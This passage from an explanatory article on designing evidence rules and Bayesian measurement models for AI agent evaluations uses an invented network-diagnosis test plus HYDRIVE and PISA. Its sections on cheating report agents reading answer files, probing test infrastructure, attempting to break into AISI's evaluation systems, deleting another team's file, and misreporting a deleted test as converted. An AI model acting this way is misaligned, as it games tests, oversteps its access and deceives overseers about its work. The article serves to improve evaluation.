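| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tries to open a server file from computer 3: fails | 8 | Lists the server's services: file service running | 8 |
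| 2 | Opens the same file from computer 1: works | 3 | Gives the router a command for another brand: error | 8 |
| 3 | Tries to contact computer 1 from computer 3: fails | 2 | Lists the server's services again: no change | 8 |
| 4 | Checks the switch port to computer 3: disabled | 1 | Checks computer 3's address: correct | 7 |
| 5 | Reports the disabled port | 1 | Misspells a command on the switch: error | 7 |
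| 6 | | | Checks computer 2's address: correct | 7 |
| 7 | | | Reports the disabled port | 7 |

The systematic agent's second test rules out five possibilities, because computer 1 depends on the same router and server. Its third test rules out a missing route, because that wouldn't stop computer 3 from reaching a neighbour. The lucky agent never looked at the port. It may have named a disabled port only because that is a common fault.

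| Observable | Systematic agent | Lucky agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device and cause correct | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted commands that ruled something out | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Commands accepted | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Possibilities left at the report | 1 | 7 |

An agent that guesses like this would usually be wrong across thirty networks, so the outcomes alone would eventually reveal the guessing. With the process observables, an evaluator can suspect it after one network and get an idea of what needs fixing.

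Recording how much each test narrowed the search can again reward luck. If an agent had checked the port of computer 3 right after step 1, it would have cut eight possibilities to one, which looks better than the systematic agent's cut from eight to three. A fairer rule uses the number of possibilities a test would leave on average. If all eight are equally likely, checking that port leaves an average of (1 × 1 + 7 × 7)/8 = 6.25. Opening the file from computer 1 leaves three possibilities if it works and five if it fails, for an average of (3 × 3 + 5 × 5)/8 = 4.25, so it was the better choice.

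### Right answers by forbidden means

An agent can also get the right answer by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates depend on the scenarios and wouldn't carry over to the network test. But with differences this large, a correct outcome is much better evidence of ability from some agents than from others.

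The four rules above would not catch every cheat. Suppose a third agent reads the file where the harness stores the planted fault. Its one command was valid and left only one possible fault, and its report is correct, so it gets full marks under all four rules. The designers need a fifth observable that records whether the agent stayed within the network under test.

Designers also have to decide what to record for the fault when an agent cheats. Recording "not found" could be unfair, because the agent might have found the fault honestly. If they leave the result blank, an agent that cheats only on hard networks would be judged only on the easy ones. It is better to move the file out of reach and run the task again.

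### Kinds of rule in AI evaluation

AI evaluators use several kinds of evidence rule, and each could score some version of the network test:

| Rule | In the network test | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | Compare the named device and cause with a key | Whether the final answer agrees with the key | How the agent got there; right answers in unexpected words |
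| Program tests | Run the agent's repair script on several networks | Whether the script works in those cases | Cases without a test; code written only to pass |
| Final-state check | Inspect the network after the agent has repaired it | Whether the fault is gone, whatever the report says | The route taken; damage outside the inspected settings |
| Weighted rubric with a model grader | Have a language model mark the report on several criteria | Qualities that are hard to program, such as a clear explanation | Anything absent from the material that the grader gets |
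| Transcript review | Have a person or a model read the full log | The order of tests, errors, shortcuts and broken rules | Events that the log doesn't record |

Program tests are weakest when an agent can pass them without doing the work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before there were teammates' submissions to copy, 33% of the agents cheated. Hiding the tests helps only if agents can't read them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes tasks based on the Ansible software in which agents could read the hidden tests.

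A final-state check doesn't rely on the agent's own account, but it covers only the parts of the system that designers thought to inspect. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent would pass a check of free space alone. For the network test, designers could compare every device's settings before and after the repair, so that any unnecessary change also becomes an observable.

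Weighted rubrics, such as the one that L2-Bench uses with a model grader, easily mix scoring with measurement. Suppose a rubric gives 50 points for the right device, 20 for the right cause and 30 for a clear explanation. An agent that names the right device and nothing else gets 50 points. So does an agent that sends the technician to the wrong device but gives the right cause and a clear explanation. The weights belong in the measurement model, and designers should keep the mark for each criterion so that they can tell these agents apart.

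Transcripts can also omit evidence. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) took an existing checklist of benchmark flaws, selected eleven criteria as particularly suitable for transcript analysis, and excluded eight others. Checking whether an agent changed something in an outside system, for instance, often requires inspecting that system directly. Transcript review therefore works best alongside a final-state check.

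### Scores that changed meaning after a transcript review

In one cybersecurity study, reading the transcripts removed more than a third of the apparent successes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating included searching the web for published solutions and reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. The lower figure may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

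When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the stricter wording backfired with four models. Agents also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a reviewer who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

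*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* covers 15 agent benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, a flaw in the test's set-up affected the result in 0% to 67% of the audited transcripts. Five of the samples contained only suspicious transcripts, so their percentages don't describe whole benchmarks. In 88% of the descriptions of misleading cases that people checked, the agent found the answer somewhere and copied it when it should have worked it out. Those scores are evidence of skill at searching, which may be useful but isn't what the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

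Sometimes the testers are at fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) analysed logs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that the prompt for one of the benchmark's official agents included real test items among its worked examples. The researchers had already finished evaluating that agent and had to remove it from the analysis.

Transcripts can also show that a low score is misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a benchmark whose instructions were to abstain, while the scaffold's instructions were to return as much context as possible. An agent that followed the scaffold's instructions would lose marks for doing so. The paper also notes that over half the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, changed in some way within a year, so an agent might fail because a website changed.

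AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that was impossible because the testers had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. An outcome score would have recorded an ordinary failure and missed both the misconfiguration and the attempted break-in. AISI now reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

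### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. This text is a work product, since the agent produces it and the harness can often save it. Designers still need to justify treating it as evidence of how the agent chose its actions, and AISI's results make that difficult. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

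If an agent writes that it will look for the answer file and then opens it, its reasoning therefore helps to establish that the act was deliberate. Reasoning that never mentions the file is only weak evidence of honesty. A rule that depends on reasoning also can't compare models fairly when evaluators can see more of it for some models than for others. AISI couldn't fully read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the actions in question.

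An agent's closing report has similar problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

Designers can deal with this by checking what an agent writes against what it did. In the network test, a rule could require the report to cite a command from the log whose output distinguishes the reported fault from the other possibilities. The lucky agent might explain convincingly why the port was disabled, but it would fail this rule because nothing in its log shows the port's state.

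### Rewarding the look of a good process

Teachers also can't be sure what a correct answer shows, now that students can get answers from AI. Gao and colleagues recommend that evidence rules for students include signs of process, such as revisions, intermediate diagrams and the order of steps. But both students and agents can imitate a good process, and developers can train models to score well on process rules without making them better at finding faults.

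A rubric might award a point if the agent "considered several explanations before reaching a conclusion". An agent can earn it by listing explanations that it never tests. Rules based on what each test ruled out are harder to satisfy this way. If the systematic agent added six pointless checks to look thorough, its share of useful commands would fall from 4 of 4 to 4 of 10. An agent could still score 1 of 1 by running one useful test and then guessing, but counting the remaining possibilities would reveal this, because eight would be left.

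A rule can also penalise good work that looks unfamiliar. If an agent collects every device's settings with one script and spots the disabled port, it has solved the problem, but a grader who expects a technician's step-by-step search might mark it down. If the claim is only about finding faults in small networks, the designers should give the agent full credit.

Designers can check for all these problems before any real agent takes the test by writing and scoring their own logs. A useful set would include the systematic log, the lucky log, the padded log, the single script and the stolen answer. If the padded log scores higher than the systematic one, or the stolen answer is scored as a diagnosis, the designers should rewrite the rules.

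## The measurement model: combining evidence with Bayesian networks

The easiest way to estimate ability from the facts that evidence rules produce about each run is to average them, but an average doesn't show why an agent did badly. An agent that finds 20% of the faults in the invented network test may plan badly, or it may plan well but not know the commands.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and get there over ramps. One failure doesn't show which of these went wrong. But if the agent does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the most likely cause is that it doesn't understand that hidden objects still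 exist. A Bayesian network makes this kind of inference numerically.

### Two abilities and two tasks

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities. The invented test needs two ability variables, planning a diagnosis (D) and knowing device commands (K). To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each ability is either present or absent. Before any testing, the designers give each a probability of 0.5 and treat them as unrelated. Arrows run from D and K to the observable variable "fault found", because a diagnosis task requires both. A conditional probability table states how likely success is for each combination:

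| Abilities present | Probability before testing | Chance of finding the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D and K | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| D only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| K only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The 0.85 allows for slips by capable agents and the 0.20 for lucky guesses. Across all four rows, the chance of success is 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.3625. The two rows with D contribute 0.2625 of that. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability of D to 0.2625 / 0.3625 = 0.724, and a failure lowers it to 0.2375 / 0.6375 = 0.373. The probability of K changes by the same amounts because the two abilities are interchangeable in the table.

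Now suppose an agent fails the diagnosis task but then passes a task that requires only commands, such as displaying the status of a named port. Agents with K pass this second task 90% of the time, and agents without K pass it 20% of the time.

| Abilities present | Before × diagnosis failed × commands passed | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D and K | 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.034 | 0.115 |
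| D only | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.040 | 0.136 |
| K only | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.180 | 0.613 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.040 | 0.136 |

Adding the rows gives 0.728 for K and 0.251 for D. The probability of D fell from 0.373 to 0.251 even though the commands task involved no planning. The agent could have failed the diagnosis because it lacked either ability. Passing the commands task makes it unlikely that missing commands were the problem, so poor planning becomes the better explanation. If the agent had failed the commands task as well, D would have risen to 0.476, because missing commands would have been enough to explain the first failure. If the agent had taken only the commands task, D would have stayed at 0.5.

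A Bayesian network can't separate the two abilities if every task requires both. An agent with only D and an agent with only K both find 20% of the faults, however many computer networks they try. After many results at that rate, the probability that the agent has D would settle at about one third, because three of the four rows fit equally well. The assembly model therefore has to include some tasks that require only one ability.

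### How abilities combine

The diagnosis task is conjunctive, meaning that an agent must have every required ability. In a compensatory task, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In the extreme case, either ability is enough. Diagnosing a network of six devices might be like this, since an agent that knows the commands can check every device without a plan.

This choice affects what the evidence means. If either ability gives a 0.85 chance of success, the same results lead to different estimates of D:

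| Result | D if both abilities are needed | D if either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault found | 0.724 | 0.618 |
| Fault not found | 0.373 | 0.240 |
| Fault not found, then commands task passed | 0.251 | 0.359 |

In the last row, passing the commands task lowers D under one rule and raises it under the other, so a designer who chose the wrong rule would update D in the wrong direction. When either ability is enough, a failure suggests that the agent has neither. The later pass suggests that it has K, so the failure was probably a slip and isn't much evidence against D.

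Psychometricians have a family of models for tests of this kind, called cognitive diagnosis models. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use a conjunctive one to analyse 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics problems:

P(success) = c^η × g^(1−η)

Here η is 1 if the examinee has every skill that the problem requires and 0 otherwise, c is the chance of success with all the skills, and g is the chance of success when at least one is missing. The invented diagnosis task fits this form with c = 0.85 and g = 0.20. They chose the conjunctive form because hard mathematics problems often take several steps, and missing one skill can make the answer wrong.

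Both patterns appear in *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a diagnostic study of 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions. One question, a puzzle about people trading books, requires following a sequence of events and keeping track of who owns what. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with one skill 22% or 33%, depending on which skill, and models with neither 10%. Another question required a dialogue in Urdu within a word limit. Models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time and models with only the Urdu skill 42%, compared with 12% for models with neither. This pattern is compensatory, but the word-count skill helped much more than the Urdu skill. These two questions are illustrations, and the skill labels are themselves estimates.

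### IRT and continuous abilities

Item response theory (IRT) is a Bayesian network with one continuous ability variable. Instead of a probability table, it uses the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2013) treats IRT as this special case. The updating works as it did for D and K, except that the tester now has a probability for every value of θ. If all items have the same a, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability within the model, so two agents with equal totals on the same items get the same estimate of θ, whichever items they got right.

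Designers again have to choose how to combine two continuous abilities. Suppose an agent's planning is 2 units above what a task demands and its command knowledge is 2 units below. With a = 1, the curve gives probabilities of 0.88 for planning and 0.12 for commands. A conjunctive model multiplies these probabilities, for a success chance of about 0.10. A compensatory model adds the margins before applying the curve, so they cancel out and the chance is 0.50.

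### One run counted twice

An agent's report names a device and a cause, and a designer might record these as two observables. Suppose both are correct and the designer uses the diagnosis table twice, counting them as separate successes. The row with both abilities becomes 0.25 × 0.85² = 0.181, and each other row becomes 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.010. The probability of D is then 0.191 / 0.211 = 0.905, compared with 0.724 for one success.

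Nothing in the run justifies the extra confidence. An agent that sees "port disabled" in a command's output learns the device and the cause at once, even if it found that output by luck. The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once D and K are known. Mislevy and colleagues make this assumption for results from different tasks, but allow results from the same task to depend on each other.

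Designers can fix this by combining device and cause into a single observable, or by giving the second result its own table, conditional on the first. Suppose agents that name the right device also name the right cause 95% of the time if they have both abilities, and 80% otherwise. The second correct answer then raises D only from 0.724 to 0.751. Designers need the same care with process observables, since one wasteful strategy can lower several at once.

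### Where the probabilities come from

The estimates depend on the table. If agents without both abilities found faults by luck 5% of the time instead of 20%, one success would raise the estimate for D to 0.90.

Designers can begin with expert judgment and revise it as data arrive. Mislevy and colleagues did this with 15 fraction problems that required different combinations of five skills. They first guessed that pupils with the required skills would solve a problem about 80% of the time and other pupils about 20%, and gave each guess the weight of 25 observations. They then used answers from 325 pupils to estimate the pupils' skills and these probabilities together. On the six problems with listed estimates, pupils with the required skills succeeded 68% to 92% of the time, and other pupils 4% to 20%.

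The finished model could identify a specific weakness. One pupil solved most of the problems except those that required simplifying a fraction. The probability that this pupil could simplify fractions fell from 62% to 6%, while the probability for borrowing rose from 41% to 70%.

Mislevy and colleagues also tried adding new problems to an existing test. They estimated the model from 225 pupils and 12 problems, then used 100 other pupils to estimate the rates for three more problems. The success rates for pupils with the skills came within 2 percentage points of the estimates from all 325 pupils, but the rates for lucky answers differed by up to 7 points. AI testers will often have far fewer than 100 independent examinees, so they would have to rely more on judgment.

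Designers can partly compensate by building examinees whose abilities they know. In the invented test, they could write a script that follows a good diagnostic plan with correct commands, then replace some of the commands with errors. If they give their guess of 0.85 the weight of 25 observations, and agents with both abilities then succeed on 45 of 75 independent attempts, the revised estimate is (0.85 × 25 + 45) / (25 + 75), or about 0.66.

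Designers also need to specify which abilities each task requires. In diagnosis models, this list is called the Q-matrix. *Curriculum Brain* (2026), which concerns school pupils, identifies building it by hand as the main barrier to using such models widely. Experts defined the Q-matrix in *From Scores to Skills* (2025), a diagnostic framework for financial language models. Liu and colleagues instead grouped problems by the similarity of their text and solutions, then revised the groups using the tested models' answers. This produced 28 skills and therefore 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible profiles, too many for standard methods that add up probabilities over every profile.

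Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the skills each question required, then merged similar skills, leaving 100. Three engineers checked 780 question-skill pairs, and for 83.6% of them a majority agreed that the question required the skill. The check did not cover required skills missing from the list, although a missing skill could cause the kind of mistake that the commands task corrected.

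### Predicting new tasks from their demands

Burden and colleagues built Bayesian networks, which they call measurement layouts, for agents that move around a simulated 3D world. A layout compares each ability with a measured feature of the task, such as the distance to the reward, and combines these comparisons into a probability of success. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which applies layouts to groups of agents, points out that layouts use observed task demands, whereas IRT estimates them. A tester can therefore estimate one agent's abilities without results from others, which helps when few agents are available to test.

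One test used 68 real competition entries and 69 tasks. The layout multiplied the ability to see the reward by the ability to navigate, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from good navigation. Burden and colleagues repeatedly set aside 20% of the tasks and predicted the results. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted results better than each agent's average success rate did.

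In the other test, one team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and a second team tried to infer them from results on 2,188 tasks. The second team's descriptions were right in about 75% of cases. On held-out tasks, the layout had a lower Brier score than the average for 21 agents, tied for four and did worse for five. For an agent that usually failed when there was a ramp, the layout scored 0.060 and the average scored 0.240. For an agent that passed every task with a fixed chance of 90%, the average did slightly better, at 0.089 against 0.099. That agent's failures were random, so the features of the tasks could not help predict them.

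*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of task demands to language models. Its collection of questions, ADeLe, has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each item on 18 scales, from 0 to "5 or above", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the task is. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the same scales, calls this approach criterion-referenced because written rubrics define the levels.

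In ADeLe, a model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, among items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding many level 5 questions would lower its average score from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at about 4.3. In the invented test, agent B found 61% of faults in networks of 20 devices and 29% in networks of 60, so its ability, measured by network size, would be about 30 devices.

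To predict success on individual items, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical classifier for each of 15 language models, using the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares ADeLe with SkillEval, which also tested a standard IRT model with one ability:

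| Method | New results on familiar items | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADeLe, demand scales | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| SkillEval, 100 skills | 0.82 | 0.72 | – | 0.47 |
| IRT, one ability | 0.86 | not possible | – | – |

The ADeLe and SkillEval figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be compared directly. But the drop from left to right matters for anyone who wants to predict performance on new work. SkillEval did no better than chance when Arda and colleagues withheld two whole benchmarks from training, which left 15 of the 100 skills with no training questions. ADeLe's performance dropped less. A language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned to predict success from the question text matched ADeLe on new items, at 0.84, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

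ADeLe's figures don't directly validate its ability profiles, because the classifiers learn from the demand ratings and don't use the 18 abilities. Its accuracy on new benchmarks was also lower for OpenAI's o1 (0.71) than for GPT-4o (0.83), which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard items. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so they would need harder items. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have since extended ADeLe by adding tendencies to the abilities.

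A further weakness of SkillEval's AUC is that it barely reflects what the system learns about a particular model. In an experiment with 200 language models that were new to the system, predictions made before seeing any of a model's answers had an AUC of 0.68, and predictions made after 7,618 answers had an AUC of 0.69. Nearly all the success at predicting which questions a model would get right came from knowing which questions are hard for models in general.

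### Finding out that the model is wrong

Designers can check a measurement model by comparing its predictions with results for different kinds of task. In the invented test, agent A found 108 of 120 faults when the complaint was accurate and 36 of 120 when it was misleading. The diagnosis table can't explain both results, because it predicts about 102 faults found in each group (with a standard deviation of about 4) if A has both abilities and about 24 in each if A lacks one.

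The solution is already in the competency model, which has a "medium" level of planning for agents that succeed only when the complaint points to the right part of the network. The simplified calculation left this level out. With it restored, the table can give different chances for the two kinds of complaint. Burden and colleagues similarly advise that if the estimates of an agent's abilities remain very uncertain, there are too few tasks or the layout lacks an important ability or bias.

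A network can predict well even when its abilities have the wrong names. One of the 30 invented agents understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout had no variable for the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent didn't understand hidden objects and had trouble with platforms. Because the cup tasks happened to be the only hidden-object tasks without platforms, this wrong explanation predicted the held-out tasks almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average. Its prediction would have been wrong for a cup task with a platform.

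Two other agents simply went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This trick works on nearly all the tasks, so the second team credited both agents with understanding hidden objects. It fails only on some tasks of one kind, where lava is in the way, and there were just 36 hidden-object tasks of that kind. Designers who suspect a shortcut should separately examine the tasks where it fails, because results from the other tasks can hide those failures.

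A detailed profile may also add little to simpler scores, so it helps to compare the two. SkillEval's skill estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out questions for the same skills. Once Arda and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks, the correlation was 0.02, so a table of those 38 averages would have contained almost the same information.

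### When an average is enough

An average is a good measurement model if the claim is about the share of tasks an agent can do and the tasks are a fair sample of the work, as when a company compares two finished helpdesk agents on networks like its own. Averages also become more accurate as results accumulate. Arda and colleagues estimated new models' benchmark scores from randomly chosen answers, using simple counting and SkillEval. With 500 answers, counting was off by 5.2 percentage points on average and SkillEval by 4.9. With 20 answers spread over five benchmarks, counting was off by 21.7 points and SkillEval by 7.5, mainly because SkillEval started from what it had learned about 3,048 other models. Predicting the same typical scores for every new model, without using any of its answers, was off by only 9.5 points.

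If the tasks are simple enough, separate averages can even show what an agent lacks, without a Bayesian network. An agent that passes 90% of commands tasks and 20% of diagnosis tasks probably needs help with planning. A network is worth building when most tasks require several abilities at once, or when each agent can attempt only a few tasks. For example, a developer deciding whether to add a command reference might have only five long runs to go on, with one or two successes and failures that each involve a different mix of abilities.

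## Lessons from simulations and games built to test people

An agent may issue hundreds of commands while looking for one fault, but the tester has only one run to judge it by. Educational testers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they began replacing separate questions with simulations. Most of their difficulties also apply to AI agents, though some are easier to solve when the test-taker is a machine.

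### HYDRIVE: faults in a fighter aircraft

HYDRIVE, the trainer for aircraft mechanics, closely resembles the invented network test. A problem begins with a video in which an F-15 fighter pilot describes a malfunction, such as rudders that don't move. The student then inspects, operates and replaces parts of a simulated aircraft to find the cause.

To choose which abilities to measure, researchers asked aircraft technicians to work through faults mentally. The technicians gave a reason for each step, interpreted a hypothetical result, and drew the system as they understood it. According to Mislevy and Gitomer, experts and novices differed in their understanding of the aircraft, their strategies, and their knowledge of test procedures. These abilities are hard to separate. A student may know to rule out a large section of a system at once, but fail to do it in the landing gear because they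 don't know how its parts connect.

The software keeps a list of the parts that could still be at fault, given what the student has seen. About 25 rules classify each sequence of actions by how it changes that list. A student can rule out a whole section, check neighbouring parts one by one, replace a part, run a redundant test or do something irrelevant. The rules work whatever route a student takes, because they refer to the list rather than to particular parts. The invented network test uses the same idea by counting the remaining possibilities.

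A Bayesian network combines the classified actions. In one example, a student makes three poor moves on canopy faults, which lowers the estimates of both strategy and knowledge of the relevant systems. The student then makes three good moves on landing-gear faults. The strategy estimate recovers, and weak knowledge of the canopy, or of mechanical or hydraulic parts, becomes the most likely explanation for the earlier mistakes.

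Experts supplied the initial probabilities for HYDRIVE's network. Mislevy and Gitomer had recently recorded 40 students working through ten problems each, but had not yet used the recordings to improve the estimates. They proposed a check in which the network would see the first two-thirds of a student's actions and predict the rest. Their paper doesn't report whether HYDRIVE's estimates correlated with work on real aircraft. *Intelligent Tutoring and Assessment Built on an Understanding of a Technical Problem-Solving* (1996) describes HYDRIVE as operational, which doesn't show that its estimates were accurate.

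### Evidence from ordinary play

Stealth assessment estimates people's abilities from a log of their actions as they play a game. Shute describes a pupil who solves puzzles by drawing levers and pulleys, without seeing any test questions. The software picks out relevant events from the log and uses them to update its estimates of the pupil's understanding of physics and qualities such as persistence.

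The OECD's test-design guide *Defining the conceptual assessment framework for complex competencies* describes a test of problem solving that researchers built into Plants vs. Zombies, a game in which players grow plants to defend a house. Plants need sun power, which players get from sunflowers, so the test counts planting sunflowers early as evidence that a player understands the constraints of the problem. However, the player might have read a strategy guide instead, and this would be an even greater concern with a language model.

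Designers of assessment games such as SimCityEDU list the kinds of action possible in each state of the game, which must include doing nothing, and link them to abilities.

Researchers can also look for evidence that nobody planned to use. In one task, students configured a computer network. Experts first wrote rules for scoring the finished work, such as counting a section as correct if data passed from one computer to another. The researchers then searched the time-stamped logs and found other possible evidence, including the number of commands, the total time and how often students switched between devices. They could combine these into a measure of efficiency.

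### PISA 2025: a test that teaches

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Its 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The round included a new assessment called Learning in the Digital World, which the OECD designed with ECD.

The OECD's *PISA 2025 Learning in the Digital World Framework (Second Draft)* (2023) sets out two main claims. The first covers solving problems with computational tools, including running experiments, analysing data, and building and debugging programs or models. The second covers how well students manage their own learning, for instance by checking their progress and persisting when a task is frustrating.

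Each student works through two 30-minute units. In a sample unit on marine conservation, students answer a few questions about graphs, follow a tutorial and practise on a model of a turtle population. They then model a larger ecosystem and look for the highest fishing rate at which its coral survives. Worked examples are available throughout. The software records how long students spend, how they test and edit their models, and which resources they use.

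Students can earn partial credit. In a programming task, they get some credit for a program that reaches the goal without using loops or functions properly, or for an unfinished program that uses them well. Scoring how students manage their learning is harder because, for example, asking for help counts as good practice only if the student is stuck and then follows the advice. The OECD planned to report problem solving on a scale and to describe learning through profiles such as "engaged learners" and "confused guessers".

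The first results came out in September 2026. *Student performance in PISA 2025* (OECD, 2026) shows that 64% of students across OECD countries reached Level 3 or above in computational problem solving. At that level, students can build working programs and run basic controlled experiments. Only half of students both reached Level 3 and showed basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. The OECD will publish the full results in May 2027. The results on how students manage their learning, the claim that depends most on interpreting behaviour, are not yet published and will appear in a separate report.

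The problem-solving scores can already be compared with other subjects. These are the average correlations within OECD countries:

| | Science | Mathematics | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational problem solving | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | – | 0.80 |
| Reading | 0.87 | 0.80 | – |

The OECD concludes that the new test measures a distinct set of skills. The correlations fit that conclusion, but they would also be lower if some students who are good at science had trouble with the unfamiliar software.

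*Evaluating Students' Scientific Inquiry Strategies in Large-Scale Digital Assessments* (Srivastava, Linsenmayer and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, examined the scoring of one modelling task taken by 6,800 students in 63 countries. The researchers scored how systematically students ran experiments and how well they inferred relationships from the results. Success depended on both prior knowledge and how students used the instruction and tools. The designers hoped to see this, but stronger students may simply make better use of any help they get.

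### Early choices change later opportunities

Two HYDRIVE students can run the same test on the same part and learn different things from it, because they have already ruled out different possible faults. The rules therefore have to take earlier actions into account. PISA's designers faced a similar problem in the conservation unit, where a student with a faulty ecosystem model could run a sound experiment and still get the wrong fishing rate. They give every student a correct model before the fishing task, which makes the task fairer but means it can't show whether students would have noticed their own mistakes.

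The lesson holds for NetArena, the generated networking benchmark, where agents repair a network. A bad repair could create a new fault that the agent then has to diagnose. With an agent, unlike a person, testers can save the network after any step, then run the same agent once from its own bad repair and once from a correct one. Over many repetitions, the difference in success rates would show how much the early mistake reduced later success. In each run, the agent's record of earlier steps should match the state of the network, because a mismatch may confuse it.

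### One run gives related evidence

Students who follow a PISA tutorial carefully will probably do better on all the later tasks in that unit. This violates the independence assumption of item response theory (IRT). The OECD considered models that represent a unit as a series of branching steps, and Bayesian networks in which ability changes over time.

HYDRIVE's network assumes that actions are independent once the relevant abilities are known, but Mislevy and Gitomer describe a case that casts doubt on this. A student who mistakes a normal reading for an abnormal one will keep suspecting parts that the software has ruled out. The student may then run several redundant tests, and the network would count each as further evidence of weakness even though they all come from one mistake.

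Agents in FaulT-Bench, the troubleshooting benchmark with misleading complaints, behaved similarly. On healthy networks, they often disproved the complaint and then kept looking for a fault. Ten pointless commands after that may reflect a single decision, so a tester shouldn't count them as ten independent failures.

An evaluation can limit the effect of a chance misreading by using many short runs instead of one long one and clearing the agent's memory before each. A habitual misreading would still affect many runs. PISA has time for only two units per student, but an agent can attempt thirty networks.

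### Examinees learn as they go

HYDRIVE is meant to teach, so evidence from a student's first problems goes out of date. One remedy Mislevy and Gitomer describe is to make the estimates less certain between problems by mixing them with an uninformative estimate.

For example, suppose the software gives a hypothetical student a 10% chance of having good strategy after a poor first problem. If it then averages that estimate with an even chance, weighting them 80% and 20%, the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 18%. The student then makes a move that is four times as likely from someone with good strategy as from someone without it. The estimate rises to 47%, compared with 31% without the averaging. However, if the student hasn't learned anything, the averaging throws away useful evidence.

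PISA is meant to measure learning, among other things. The simplest method in the OECD's draft predicts each student's later performance from the opening questions and treats a better-than-predicted result as a sign of learning. But extra effort or ease with the software could produce the same result.

Agents can also learn within a run. This may partly explain why models in AISI's experiments on Humanity's Last Exam gained more from a larger budget when they got feedback on each answer, although they also knew from the feedback when to stop guessing.

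Testers can measure an agent's learning more directly than a student's, because they can clear its memory. In the invented network test, they could run an agent on the tenth network with an empty memory, then run it again after it has worked through the other nine. If it succeeds in 50% of the runs with an empty memory and 70% of the runs with prior experience, working through the earlier networks raised its success rate by 20 percentage points.

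### The interface can hide the ability

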